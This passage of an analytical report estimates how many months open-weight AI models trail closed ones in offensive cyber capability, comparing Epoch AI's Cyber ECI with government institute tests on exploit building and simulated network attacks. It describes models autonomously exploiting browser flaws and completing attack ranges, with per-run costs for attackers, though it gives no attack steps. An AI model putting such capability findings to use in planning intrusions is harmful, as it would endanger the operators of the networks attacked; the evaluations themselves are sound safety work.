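According to Epoch AI's FAQ, a gain of five points when the ECI launched corresponded roughly to a doubling of a model's time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR based on how long people need for the tasks that a model can do. Suppose the same relation held in cybersecurity, and that Epoch AI published time horizons instead of index scores. The leaders' time horizons would be about 4.6 times as long as GLM-5.3's, since 11 points are 2.2 doublings. That sounds very different from "11 points", though neither description is more correct. Mythos Preview, released on 7 April, would still be the first model above GLM-5.3.

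The interpolated dates are somewhat less robust, because a straight line on one scale is a curve on another. On the time-horizon scale, 17 March becomes 13 March and 3 April becomes 30 March. But any order-preserving rescaling keeps both dates between the two releases, so it can move them by a few weeks at most.

The lag in months could still be wrong if the models are ranked in the wrong order. If better data put GLM-5.3 below GPT-5.4, the lag would change in months as well as in index points.

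Unlike the lag, the gap in points shows how far the leaders have moved on since they passed GLM-5.3's level. The general frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI's method makes the Cyber ECI rise at about the same overall pace, so 11 points should normally take a little over nine months. Closed models covered them in seven months at most, so they must have improved unusually fast, mostly because of their gains in April.

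### The April jump

From early 2025 until Anthropic released Mythos Preview to its partners, scores on the Cyber ECI followed a roughly straight line. Epoch AI found in its June analysis that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, meaning that at the earlier pace closed models would not have matched its score until about November. GPT-5.5, released later in the same month as Mythos Preview, was about three months ahead.

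Both figures are uncertain, with 90% intervals of 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5. Neither interval includes zero, so Epoch AI can be fairly confident that both models beat the trend, though it can't say precisely by how much. Much of Mythos Preview's improvement came from its results on ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's cyber ranges and the smart-contract test SCONE-Bench. Based on its own tests, AISI also describes the two models' advances as some of the largest it has seen.

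"Months ahead of trend" and the lag are different quantities, though both are measured in months. Epoch AI calculates months ahead of trend from the distance between a model's score and a straight trend line, so the result depends on how the index spaces scores as well as how it ranks models.

Assuming that the trend rises at the general index's rate of 14 points a year gives a rough estimate of how much of GLM-5.3's lag is due to the jump. Seven months at that rate is about eight points, so the trend stood near 157 when Mythos Preview scored 165, and would have reached 160 at the end of June. The same calculation from GPT-5.5 gives the beginning of June. If closed models had kept to the trend, GLM-5.3 would have been about one and a half to two and a half months behind them at its announcement, and three and a half to four and a half months behind in October.

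On these central estimates, the jump accounts for two to three months of the lag. The calculation is uncertain because the intervals are wide and because it combines a trend from June with scores from October, after Epoch AI had added benchmarks. Given GPT-5.5's interval alone, the trend could have reached 160 at any time from the start of April to the start of August. If it did so in April, the jump explains almost none of the lag; if in August, GLM-5.3 was nearly level with the trend when Z.ai announced it.

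The trend would have reached about 164 or 165 by mid-October, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored 171. Closed models had apparently kept most of the lead over the trend that they gained in April. If Mythos Preview had been an isolated success, the trend would probably have caught up, or nearly caught up, by then.

### If the scores are wrong

Where the frontier rises steeply, as it does in this jump, even a large error in an open-weight model's score changes the estimated lag very little. Between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview, each point on the index corresponds to about four days. At the ordinary pace of 14 points a year, each point would correspond to about 26 days.

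The next table varies GLM-5.3's score and keeps the closed models' scores fixed. The middle column includes Mythos Preview in the frontier, and the last column excludes it. All lags are measured to 16 October, and subtracting 2.1 months gives the lag to the August announcement.

| GLM-5.3's assumed score | Lag with Mythos Preview | Lag without Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| 157 | 7.4 months | 7.4 months |
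| 158 | 7.3 months | 7.1 months |
| 160 (published) | 7.0 months | 6.4 months |
| 162 | 6.7 months | 5.8 months |
| 165 | 6.3 months | Under 5.8 months |

Raising GLM-5.3's score by five points, which would make it as capable as Mythos Preview, would shorten the estimated lag by less than a month if Mythos Preview counts towards the frontier. Lowering the score could change the estimate more. Below 157, the score falls on the older, less steep part of the trend, where each point lost adds almost a month. At 155 the lag would be about nine months. Epoch AI worries in its FAQ that makers of open-weight models train harder for the benchmarks, which would make their scores too high.

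The closed models' scores could be wrong too. If GPT-5.4's score should have been 160, closed models reached GLM-5.3's level by 5 March at the latest, and the October lag was at least 7.4 months. If GPT-5.5's score should have been 160 and Mythos Preview is left out, the lag was 5.8 months.

Some errors matter less than the intervals suggest, because they affect all models together. In the data behind Epoch AI's general-ability comparison, GPT-5 has an interval from 146.4 to 157.6, even though its score is 150 by definition. That width presumably reflects uncertainty about the position of the whole scale, and moving every model up by three points wouldn't change the ranking. Ranking models requires the probability that one is better than another, which Álvarez and Barry's new method for the general index provides. In the November issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026)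 report that GPT-6 Astra has a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, which was three points below it in October. GLM-5.3's cyber score is also three points above GPT-5.4's, but it would be rash to apply the same 99% there, because the cyber scores are based on fewer tests and still come from the older method.

At the published score, leaving out Mythos Preview moves the interpolated date by only 17 days and reduces the lag from 7.0 to 6.4 months. There is a decent argument for leaving it out, since very few people could use the model. The same standard should then apply to GLM-5.3, whose weights nobody outside Z.ai and its partners could download until 28 August. GLM-5.3's weights were released 4.2 months after GPT-5.5's general release. That is probably the fairest single figure for how long the public had a closed model at this level before it had an open-weight one.

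### Newer models

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174 on the general ECI, five points above the previous record. Bogaart and colleagues reported this result but no new Cyber ECI scores, so the two scores of 171 remain the highest published on that index. Fable 5.2 would probably exceed them. That would widen the gap in points but wouldn't change GLM-5.3's lag in months, because the date on which closed models passed 160 would stay the same.

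A better open-weight model would change Epoch's estimate, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a plausible candidate. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts it 93 days behind the closed frontier in general ability on 3 December, which would make it about as good as the best closed models of early September.

General ability is an uncertain guide to hacking ability. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026), a leaderboard from a company that sells security exercises for training AI, tested models on 100 web-security exercises. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 12. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from another Chinese company that usually publishes its weights, solved 21, and the leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (July), solved 22. This is one test of one kind of hacking, and too little data to calculate a Cyber ECI, but it suggests that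 the model that replaces GLM-5.3 at the top of the open-weight ranking may not be the one with the best general scores.

An open-weight model will need a large improvement to shorten the October-style count. Suppose one had scored 165 on 3 December, matching Mythos Preview. Its lag behind that closed model, which dates from 7 April, would have been 7.9 months, compared with 8.0 to 8.6 months for GLM-5.3 counted to the same day. To shorten the lag much further, it would have to score above 165 and reach a level that closed models attained only later in the year.

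## Whether the lag is longer in cyber than in general ability

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were four months behind closed ones in general ability, which is shorter than its estimate of six to seven months in cyber. Most of the difference, and perhaps all of it, comes from counting the two lags by different rules.

### The estimates for general ability

Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate covers almost three years, starting in January 2023. Over that period, the best open-weight models reached a given score on the general ECI an average of 3.5 months after the best closed models, which is rounded to three in the headline. The 90% interval was 1.1 to 5.3 months. At any given time, the best open-weight score was an average of 7 points lower than the best closed score, with an interval from 0 to 14.

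The lag has varied widely around the average. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. Both open-weight models scored a point or two lower than the closed models, but Epoch AI treats them as caught up because it ignores differences that are not statistically significant.

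For its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI treated near-ties in a similar way but averaged the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May. For each day, it took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the latest date on which the closed frontier was not significantly better. It resampled the benchmark results many times and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the samples.

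This generous rule gives an average lag of four months. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to score higher outright, the average rose to six months. The gap in points, which doesn't depend on the rule, averaged 8, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11. The frontier in general ability rises by about 14 points a year, so 8 points represent roughly seven months of progress, which is closer to the stricter rule's six months than to the generous rule's four.

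Open-weight models also show a similar lag on at least one narrow benchmark unrelated to security. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that they were about seven months behind on a test of visual and spatial reasoning, in which models answer questions about 60 photos of IKEA furniture during assembly. The best score on the test had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months.

Raschka uses another general index, from Artificial Analysis, and counts the days from the release of publicly available closed models to the release of open-weight ones. The lag at release ranges from two to six months, depending on the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it was released on 4 November 2026, and the 93 days reported for 3 December include the 29 days after its release. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on its release on 1 December and 177 two days later. Among earlier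 models, Llama 3.1-405B was 71 days behind at release, Kimi K3 was 95 and DeepSeek-R1 was 130.

### Counting both lags the same way

Lee and Barry's figure describes one open-weight model on a single day. The closest equivalent for general ability comes from applying the stricter rule to the last day of the May analysis. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released in April, had the best open-weight score that day, 151.6. The first closed model to score higher was apparently Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, which scored 153.5.

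The table compares this count with two other pairs. All the figures are reconstructed from published scores and release dates.

| How the lag is counted | General ability | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Back from one day to the first closed model with a higher score | 6.3 months (Kimi K2.6, on 28 May) | 6.3 months (GLM-5.3, on 16 October) |
| From the first publicly available closed model at that level to the release of the weights | 3.1 months (Kimi K3), 2.1 months (Kimi K3.1 Pro), 5.7 months (Amazon Ergo) | 4.2 months (GLM-5.3) |
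| From the closed model that CAISI found most similar to GLM-5.2, to GLM-5.2's release | 6.1 months | 4.3 months |

The exact match in the top row is a coincidence, because both counts depend on the day chosen. But Kimi K2.6 had been available for 38 days and GLM-5.3 for 49, which is close enough for a reasonably fair comparison, and that comparison shows no extra lag in cyber.

The generous rule can also be applied to GLM-5.3, which would have to beat Mythos Preview, a model five points ahead of it, in 5% of the samples. That is plausible because the scores may come from only a few tests. If it did, the lag would be counted from no earlier than the release of the next frontier model, probably Mythos 5 on 9 June. The cyber lag in October would then be at most 4.2 months, about the same as the general estimate of four months.

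By Raschka's method, GLM-5.3 took about a month longer to catch up in cyber than Kimi K3 did in general ability, and two months longer than Kimi K3.1 Pro. But GLM and Kimi come from different companies, and Amazon Ergo took longer to catch up than any of these models.

The comparison in the bottom row avoids that problem because it covers one model, one tester and one release date. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, but similar in cyber to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Its lag was therefore nearly two months shorter in cyber than in general ability. "Similar" is a loose standard, and GLM-5.2 is the predecessor of GLM-5.3, but this is still the best-controlled comparison of the two lags, and its result is the opposite of the one in Epoch AI's headlines.

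The choice of tests can change the estimated lag in general ability by almost three months, about as much as the supposed difference between general ability and cyber. GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in general ability on the Artificial Analysis index that yaroslavvb used, and 6.1 months behind by CAISI's match.

### Public and private benchmarks

Developers can train on a public benchmark's questions, on purpose or by accident, and makers of open-weight models may do so more than others. The makers of a private benchmark keep its questions secret.

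In a 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks, open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on the eight private ones, so the public benchmarks understated the lag by almost a factor of two. These estimates came from about 110 intervals, each running from the date a closed model first passed a score threshold to the date an open-weight model passed it. Thresholds were usually set at every five percentage points. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds on its release on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 passed the same ones on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

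The factor may be too high, because several problems make the private lag look longer. People who run private benchmarks don't want to send their questions to a Chinese developer, so they often run its model through a hosting company that promises not to store them. These companies sometimes introduce small, hard-to-detect faults that lower a model's scores. Some private benchmarks were also not fully private. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, for example, which could have helped closed models pass thresholds early. And some of the scores from 2023 and 2024 came from the developers themselves.

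The general pattern is better supported than the factor. The public and private sets have no benchmarks in common, yet both show the lag at its smallest around January 2025 and growing since. Epoch AI also warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, so its estimate of four months may be too low. A practical test also supports the pattern. Epoch AI staff gave six models 11 tasks from their own work, and Mantell and Stewart report that open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks, on which closed models did best.

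An index built on published scores has the same problem. Only the owners of the private tests in Epoch AI's Cyber ECI can run them, so GLM-5.3's score probably depends more on public tests than its American rivals' scores do. If public tests understated its lag by the full factor, the 4.7 months between Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights would become eight or nine months.

That is a guess, and it wouldn't show that the lag is longer in cyber, because the general index has the same bias. The comparison would change only if one index relied more on public tests than the other when scoring open-weight models.

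### Models that developers hold back

Every estimate of the lag starts from the first date on which a closed model is known to have reached some level of capability. If a developer reached that level earlier with a model it kept secret, the true lag is longer. Secret closed models cannot make the lag shorter, so in this respect all the figures above are lower bounds.

Epoch AI says its May figure may also be too low because its index includes only models with enough public results, and the leading companies sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Raschka makes the same point about his own figures.

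The size of the error is unknown, but two partial releases give a rough idea of it. If Anthropic had kept both Mythos Preview and its scores secret, GPT-5.5 would have been the first closed model known to score above 160 in cyber, 16 days later. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October, according to Mantell and Stewart, so a count based on public availability starts 13 days late. The time a finished model spends inside the company before anyone outside hears of it adds to this delay and could be much longer.

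The error may be larger in cyber, because developers may withhold a model for being good at hacking, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. However, Anthropic published that model's results, and a company that wants to warn defenders has a reason to publish such results.

The lag concerns what people can download, so an open-weight developer's unreleased models don't cancel out this error. A model on Z.ai's own servers doesn't count until its weights are public. If the question were how far the developers' skills lag, that model would count, and the error could go in either direction.

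Missing test results can make the lag look too long. Epoch AI noted in October 2025 that recent open-weight models such as gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2 did not yet have enough results for a score, and that the current gap probably looked larger than it was. The same could easily happen in cyber, which has fewer test results.

### What could make the cyber lag longer

One possible cause is that open-weight developers train their models less on security work, but there is little evidence for this. Z.ai improved GLM-5.3 quickly through post-training alone, which shows that such training can make a large difference, but not that open-weight developers do less of it than closed ones. CAISI's result for GLM-5.2 counts against the idea, because a model with too little cyber training should do worse in cyber than in general ability, and GLM-5.2 did better.

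The small number of cyber tests is also a weak explanation for why the lag looks longer in cyber, because it makes the estimate less certain but could push it in either direction. It would bias the estimate toward a longer lag only if a strong open-weight model had been tested too little to score, and no such model is known.

The April jump at the closed frontier has the best evidence, and it seems to have been much bigger in cyber than in general ability. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the general score rose two points in Epoch AI's May data, from 156.1 to 158.2, while the cyber score rose five. GLM-5.3's score falls within that jump, which probably added two to three months to its lag.

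If this is the cause, the extra lag may be temporary. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that the gap moves in cycles. A leading company pulls ahead with an advance, then others work out what it did and copy it, partly through distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). The paper divides the history of language models into three eras and finds that the time open-weight models took to match the first closed model halved from each era to the next.

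Three eras are too few to establish a rule, and the choice of models and benchmarks for each involved judgement. The finding and the evidence that the lag has grown since January 2025 can both be true, despite their apparent conflict. Open models can take less time to match the first model of each new era while closed models keep improving quickly after it.

The jump also helps reconcile CAISI's result with Epoch AI's. GLM-5.2 reached a level that closed models had reached in February, before the jump, and its lag was shorter in cyber than in general ability. GLM-5.3 reached a level that closed models passed in March or April, and its lag in cyber was about the same as in general ability. Open-weight models may therefore have trailed closed ones by less in cyber than in general ability until the closed frontier jumped.

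## Tests by government institutes

Epoch AI depends on results that others publish, but a government institute can run every model through the same exercises. Three institutes did this with leading open-weight models in 2026: AISI in Britain, CAISI in the United States, and Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency.

### Short tasks

AISI published its first public estimate of the lag in July 2026. It picked GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two candidates for the best open-weight model in cyber, and looked for the closed models that did about equally well.

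Most of the evidence comes from 70 tasks that each test a particular skill. A model might have to exploit a vulnerability, break into a website, attack weak encryption, or work out what a program does without seeing its source code. AISI sorts the tasks by how much experience a person would typically need to solve them.

| Level | Typical solver | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with a technical background but little security experience, such as a data analyst | 18 |
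| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

AISI gave every model five attempts at each task, 350 in all, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.) AISI then compared the models' average success rates.

GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models from four months earlier. In the newsletter *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) puts the gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 at 4.3 months. AISI found DeepSeek V4-Pro comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it. Clark places V4-Pro between Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and GPT-5, from August 2025, which would make its lag a bit more than five months.

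AISI found that GLM-5.2 kept up with its closed counterparts at all four levels of difficulty. This finding is least certain at the hardest level, expert, which has only eight tasks. A model that reliably solves one more of them gains 12.5 percentage points.

The limit of 2.5 million tokens might also have concealed differences that appear when models have longer to work. But when AISI raised the limit to 50 million and used its full set of 96 tasks, the same closed models were the closest matches. AISI reports the smaller set of 70 tasks because it also has results on those for older models.

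Matching an open-weight model to the closed model closest to it in ability gives only a rough estimate of the lag. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, for example, came out about two and a half months apart. In June, an open-weight model exactly halfway between them in ability would have a lag of about five and a half months, but a tester who had to pick one of the two would report either four or seven.

In similar internal tests, AISI had found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 trailed closed ones by six to ten months. The lag in cyber therefore seems to have shrunk by roughly a third, while the lag in the comparison of 17 mostly general benchmarks grew after January 2025. Both findings could be right, because Z.ai designed GLM-5.2 for long programming jobs, and programming skill probably helps a model more in cybersecurity than elsewhere.

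If anything, AISI thinks it slightly underrated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to find the settings that suited them best.

The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about a forty-fifth as much. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so it may have paid different amounts.

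### Long attacks on a simulated network

For the lag study, AISI also used one of its cyber ranges, "The Last Ones", which simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model got ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and its score was the average number of steps it completed.

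Both open-weight models lagged further behind here than on the short tasks. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a closed model released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier in cyber even when it was released.

AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks. It has far fewer ranges than tasks, although its other ranges gave broadly similar results. It also can't tell why a model gets stuck. The model may lack the hacking skill for a particular step, or it may lose track of a plan that has been running for hours, which would be a more general weakness.

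GLM-5.2's runs illustrate the difficulty. The model reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other, kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, and then stalled. Because the steps come in a fixed order, a model stuck at one gets no credit for later steps it might have managed. A single hard step could therefore account for much of the difference between a lag of four months and one of seven.

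One full-length run cost roughly $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one with Opus. The extra runs would help if DeepSeek occasionally got further, but not if it failed at the same point every time.

The next open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, came out on 16 July 2026, with its weights due by 27 July. The British and American institutes tested it together and found that it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 completed the entire attack in one of its ten runs.

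Anthropic's Mythos Preview had been the first model of any kind to do that, in April. In AISI's later tests, a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished the range in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. If one complete attack counts as catching up, open-weight models took 3.6 months, measured from Mythos Preview's release on 7 April to the due date for Kimi K3's weights. Kimi K3 was much further behind the leaders in the average number of steps completed.

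An attacker who can keep trying may care more about the one success than about the average. But ten attempts are too few to estimate reliably how often Kimi K3 would succeed in a longer series. A model that finishes the range once in twenty attempts on average has a 40% chance of finishing it at least once in ten attempts.

"The Last Ones" is also easier than a real company network. No one defends it, models are not penalized for setting off alarms, and its designers included a route for the attacker to find. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if it was first given access.

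The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol performed best on "The Last Ones" in July, ahead of Mythos 5. AISI then tested closed models on Zero Energy, a harder range that simulates a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted route in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, whereas GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

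There were eleven of those runs, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) attributes the missing twelfth to an unrelated infrastructure fault. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs. This network had no defenders either, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Even so, GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. This fits Epoch AI's finding that GPT-6 Astra is well above GLM-5.3, though AISI's results on Zero Energy so far cover only OpenAI's models.

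### CAISI's scale and its result for GLM-5.2

CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026 and found the model's cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. AISI also matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6 on its short tasks, which differ from CAISI's tests.

Like Epoch AI, CAISI combines many results into one number per model using item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. Its formula is Epoch AI's curve without the slope parameter, so a given advantage in ability multiplies a model's odds of success by the same factor on every task. CAISI chose the simpler version because it is easy to use and predicts results well.

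CAISI then scales the scores so that a 400-point gain multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, as in chess ratings. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model with a 50% chance has odds of 1, and a model 400 points better has odds of 10, or a 91% chance. On a harder task, where the weaker model succeeds 10% of the time, the stronger one succeeds 53% of the time. A gain of about 120 points doubles the odds.

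CAISI also fits its model to individual tasks, whereas Epoch AI treats a benchmark's average score as one observation. A benchmark with hundreds of tasks can therefore influence CAISI's numbers much more than one with forty.

The cyber estimates draw on four benchmarks. Two are older ones, Cybench and CVE-Bench. The others are ExploitBench, with its 41 flaws in a component of the Chrome browser, and CTF-Archive, a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag tasks that CAISI assembled from an Arizona State University training site. CAISI gives these scores for the two newer benchmarks:

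| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (restricted) | 57.2% | 65.6% |

GLM-5.2's odds of solving the capture-the-flag tasks were about 0.65, and GPT-5.5's were about 2.4, or 3.7 times as high. If all the tasks were equally hard, the two models would be roughly 230 points apart on CAISI's scale. The real gap is probably larger, because the tasks vary in difficulty, which pulls average scores closer together.

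GLM-5.2 was furthest behind at building exploits. Its score was 60% of Mythos Preview's on the capture-the-flag tasks but only 37% on ExploitBench. Among the closed models, GPT-5.5 was ahead on one test and Mythos Preview was well ahead on the other. A tester who used only one of these benchmarks could easily estimate a different lag.

To make sure it was running GLM-5.2 properly, CAISI used the slightly compressed version that Z.ai seems to offer customers, and repeated two of Z.ai's published tests in science and mathematics to check that it got the same results. A later Japanese test of GLM-5.3 showed how much difference such checks can make.

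### Building exploits with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Kimi K3 was only a modest improvement on GLM-5.2 in ExploitBench. The joint British and American test gave it 32.2%, against 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. (CAISI's own figure for GLM-5.2 two weeks earlier was three points lower, which gives some idea of how much these scores vary from one test to another.)

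The difference was largest at the highest level of control, where a model makes the software run arbitrary code. Kimi K3 achieved this for none of the 41 flaws, while the leading American models did so for an average of 20. UK AISI and CAISI also placed Kimi K3 on the 400-point scale, but they used only ExploitBench, so its position is less certain than other models'.

GLM-5.3 came out a few weeks later and was much better at this. In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to Fasano and colleagues. It scored about 9.8 out of 16 points (61%) on ExploitBench in CAISI's testing.

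That figure comes from 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a news report on the assessment of GLM-5.3 that Japan's AI Safety Institute published on 30 October. On 2 October the institute had concluded from tests of GLM-5.2 that advanced exploit-building had so far spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. GLM-5.3 had been out for more than a month by then, so the institute tested it in the same way.

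GLM-5.3 initially averaged 0.61 points out of 16, implausibly far below its predecessor's 2.80. The institute checked the logs and found that in 32 of the 41 tasks GLM-5.3 had never called the tool that graded its work. The setup was also losing most of the model's reasoning, which appeared in only 6.4% of the recorded exchanges.

The institute changed three settings. It sent the model's earlier reasoning back to it at each new step, kept new reasoning in the working text, and explicitly switched on the reasoning mode. GLM-5.3 then used the grading tool 181 times instead of 19, and its average rose to 8.34, almost fourteen times the first result. Because it made the three changes together, the institute can't tell which mattered most.

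| Model | Average score out of 16 | Flaws where it reached the highest of five levels | Flaws where it reached one of the top three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 (52.1%) | 8 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 (32.6%) | 1 | 19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 (21.0%) | 0 | 5 |

In seven of its eight best results, GLM-5.3 got the browser component to run code of the model's choosing.

The institute re-ran both GLM models after fixing the settings but kept its earlier score for Opus 4.8, so the comparison may be slightly unfair to Opus. CAISI's score for Opus 4.8 was higher, at 38.1%, but GLM-5.3 still scored well above that. The two institutes' scores for GLM-5.2 are nearly the same, at 21.0% and 21.4%, which suggests that the corrected Japanese setup works.

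If the Japanese institute had published its first result, GLM-5.3 would have looked worse than its predecessor. Mistakes of this kind, like the hosting faults that affect private benchmarks, tend to make the lag look longer than it is. They are more likely with open-weight models because whoever runs one has to correctly configure many settings that a closed model's developer would normally handle.

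The three published ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.3 were also calculated under different rules. The Japanese institute allowed one attempt per flaw, and CAISI kept the best of three. Z.ai's score of about 8.70 combines everything the model achieved across three attempts, according to its model card. CAISI's 61% is higher than the 57.2% it recorded for Mythos Preview in July, but it didn't describe a best-of-three rule then, so the two may not be comparable. The Japanese institute's score puts GLM-5.3 above GPT-5.5 and slightly below Mythos Preview. Even CAISI's 61% is well below the 76.2% that the leading American models scored in July.

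This is hard to reconcile with Z.ai's statement that GLM-5.3 is better at finding flaws than at exploiting them in depth. The model may still be relatively stronger at finding flaws, but it has also improved greatly at exploiting them.

Running all 41 tasks with GLM-5.3 took 74 hours and cost an estimated $679, or about $17 per flaw. GLM-5.3 used more tokens than the other two models to reach the lowest level of success, an average of 11.3 million, but its tokens are cheaper, so this cost $3.70, compared with $7.26 for Opus 4.8.

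The Japanese institute gives several warnings about its results. The test runs the browser component without the sandbox that confines it in a real browser, so a successful exploit here would not be enough to take over someone's computer. The flaws are old and public, and GLM-5.3's training data may have included descriptions of them, or even working exploits. The test doesn't measure whether the model can find new flaws. The grading tool checks that the submitted code did what it was supposed to, but not which flaw it used. The institute also warns that a failure under one set of conditions doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability, because attackers can adapt an open-weight model and its tools however they like.

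### The lags on one definition

AISI and CAISI compared the release dates of models. Lee and Barry counted back from October, seven weeks after GLM-5.3's weights came out, so their estimate of six to seven months looks longer than most of the institutes' results. In the table, every lag runs from the closed model's release to the release of the open-weight model's weights.

| Tester and test | Open-weight model | Closed model at about the same level | Lag in months |
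|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Models from January to September 2025 | Various | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 |
| AISI, 70 short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 |
| CAISI, combined cyber benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 |
| AISI, average steps on "The Last Ones" | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
| AISI, average steps on "The Last Ones" | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 |
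| UK AISI / CAISI, first complete run of "The Last Ones" | Kimi K3 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3.6 |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, ExploitBench | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview | 4.7 |
| Epoch AI, Cyber ECI | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.5 | 4.2 |

The last three lags are calculated from published scores and release dates; the testers did not state them. The closed models' scores in the Japanese row come from CAISI. Epoch AI's row uses GPT-5.5 because its score is nearest to GLM-5.3's; using Mythos Preview instead would give a lag of 4.7 months.

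Counted this way, Epoch AI's result is almost the same as what both institutes found for GLM-5.2 two months earlier. The lag did not grow between July and October, although the headline figures changed from "four to seven" months to "six to seven". By Epoch AI's method, CAISI's result for GLM-5.2 would already have been 5.0 months on the day CAISI finished its assessment.

The steady lag is a little surprising. AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its result whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 repeated a large part of them within weeks. If the April jumps added two or three months to GLM-5.3's lag, as the trend calculation suggests, open-weight models were otherwise catching up quickly, and the jumps cancelled out most of that gain.

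Some rows in the table share tests, so the agreement between testers is weaker evidence than the number of rows suggests. Epoch AI's index includes AISI's tasks and ranges and three of CAISI's four cyber benchmarks. A flaw in ExploitBench, for instance, would affect the American, Japanese and Epoch AI results. AISI's short tasks and CAISI's benchmarks are the most independent pair in the table, and they produced the same result for GLM-5.2.

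The main exception is long attacks, where AISI found a lag of about seven months or more for both models it tested. The two rows for GLM-5.3 don't show whether that has changed. ExploitBench tests models on one flaw at a time, and the Cyber ECI combines ranges with many shorter exercises. A model could therefore match GPT-5.5 on the Cyber ECI and still get stuck partway through an attack on a network.

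## Tests by the developer, a rival and a security firm

Z.ai, Anthropic and the security firm Irregular have also tested GLM-5.3, and all three had a commercial interest in the results. Z.ai was selling the model, Anthropic sells competing ones, and Irregular's business depends on developers and their customers taking AI attacks seriously. Their results imply quite different lags, mainly because they tested different skills.

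### Z.ai's own scores

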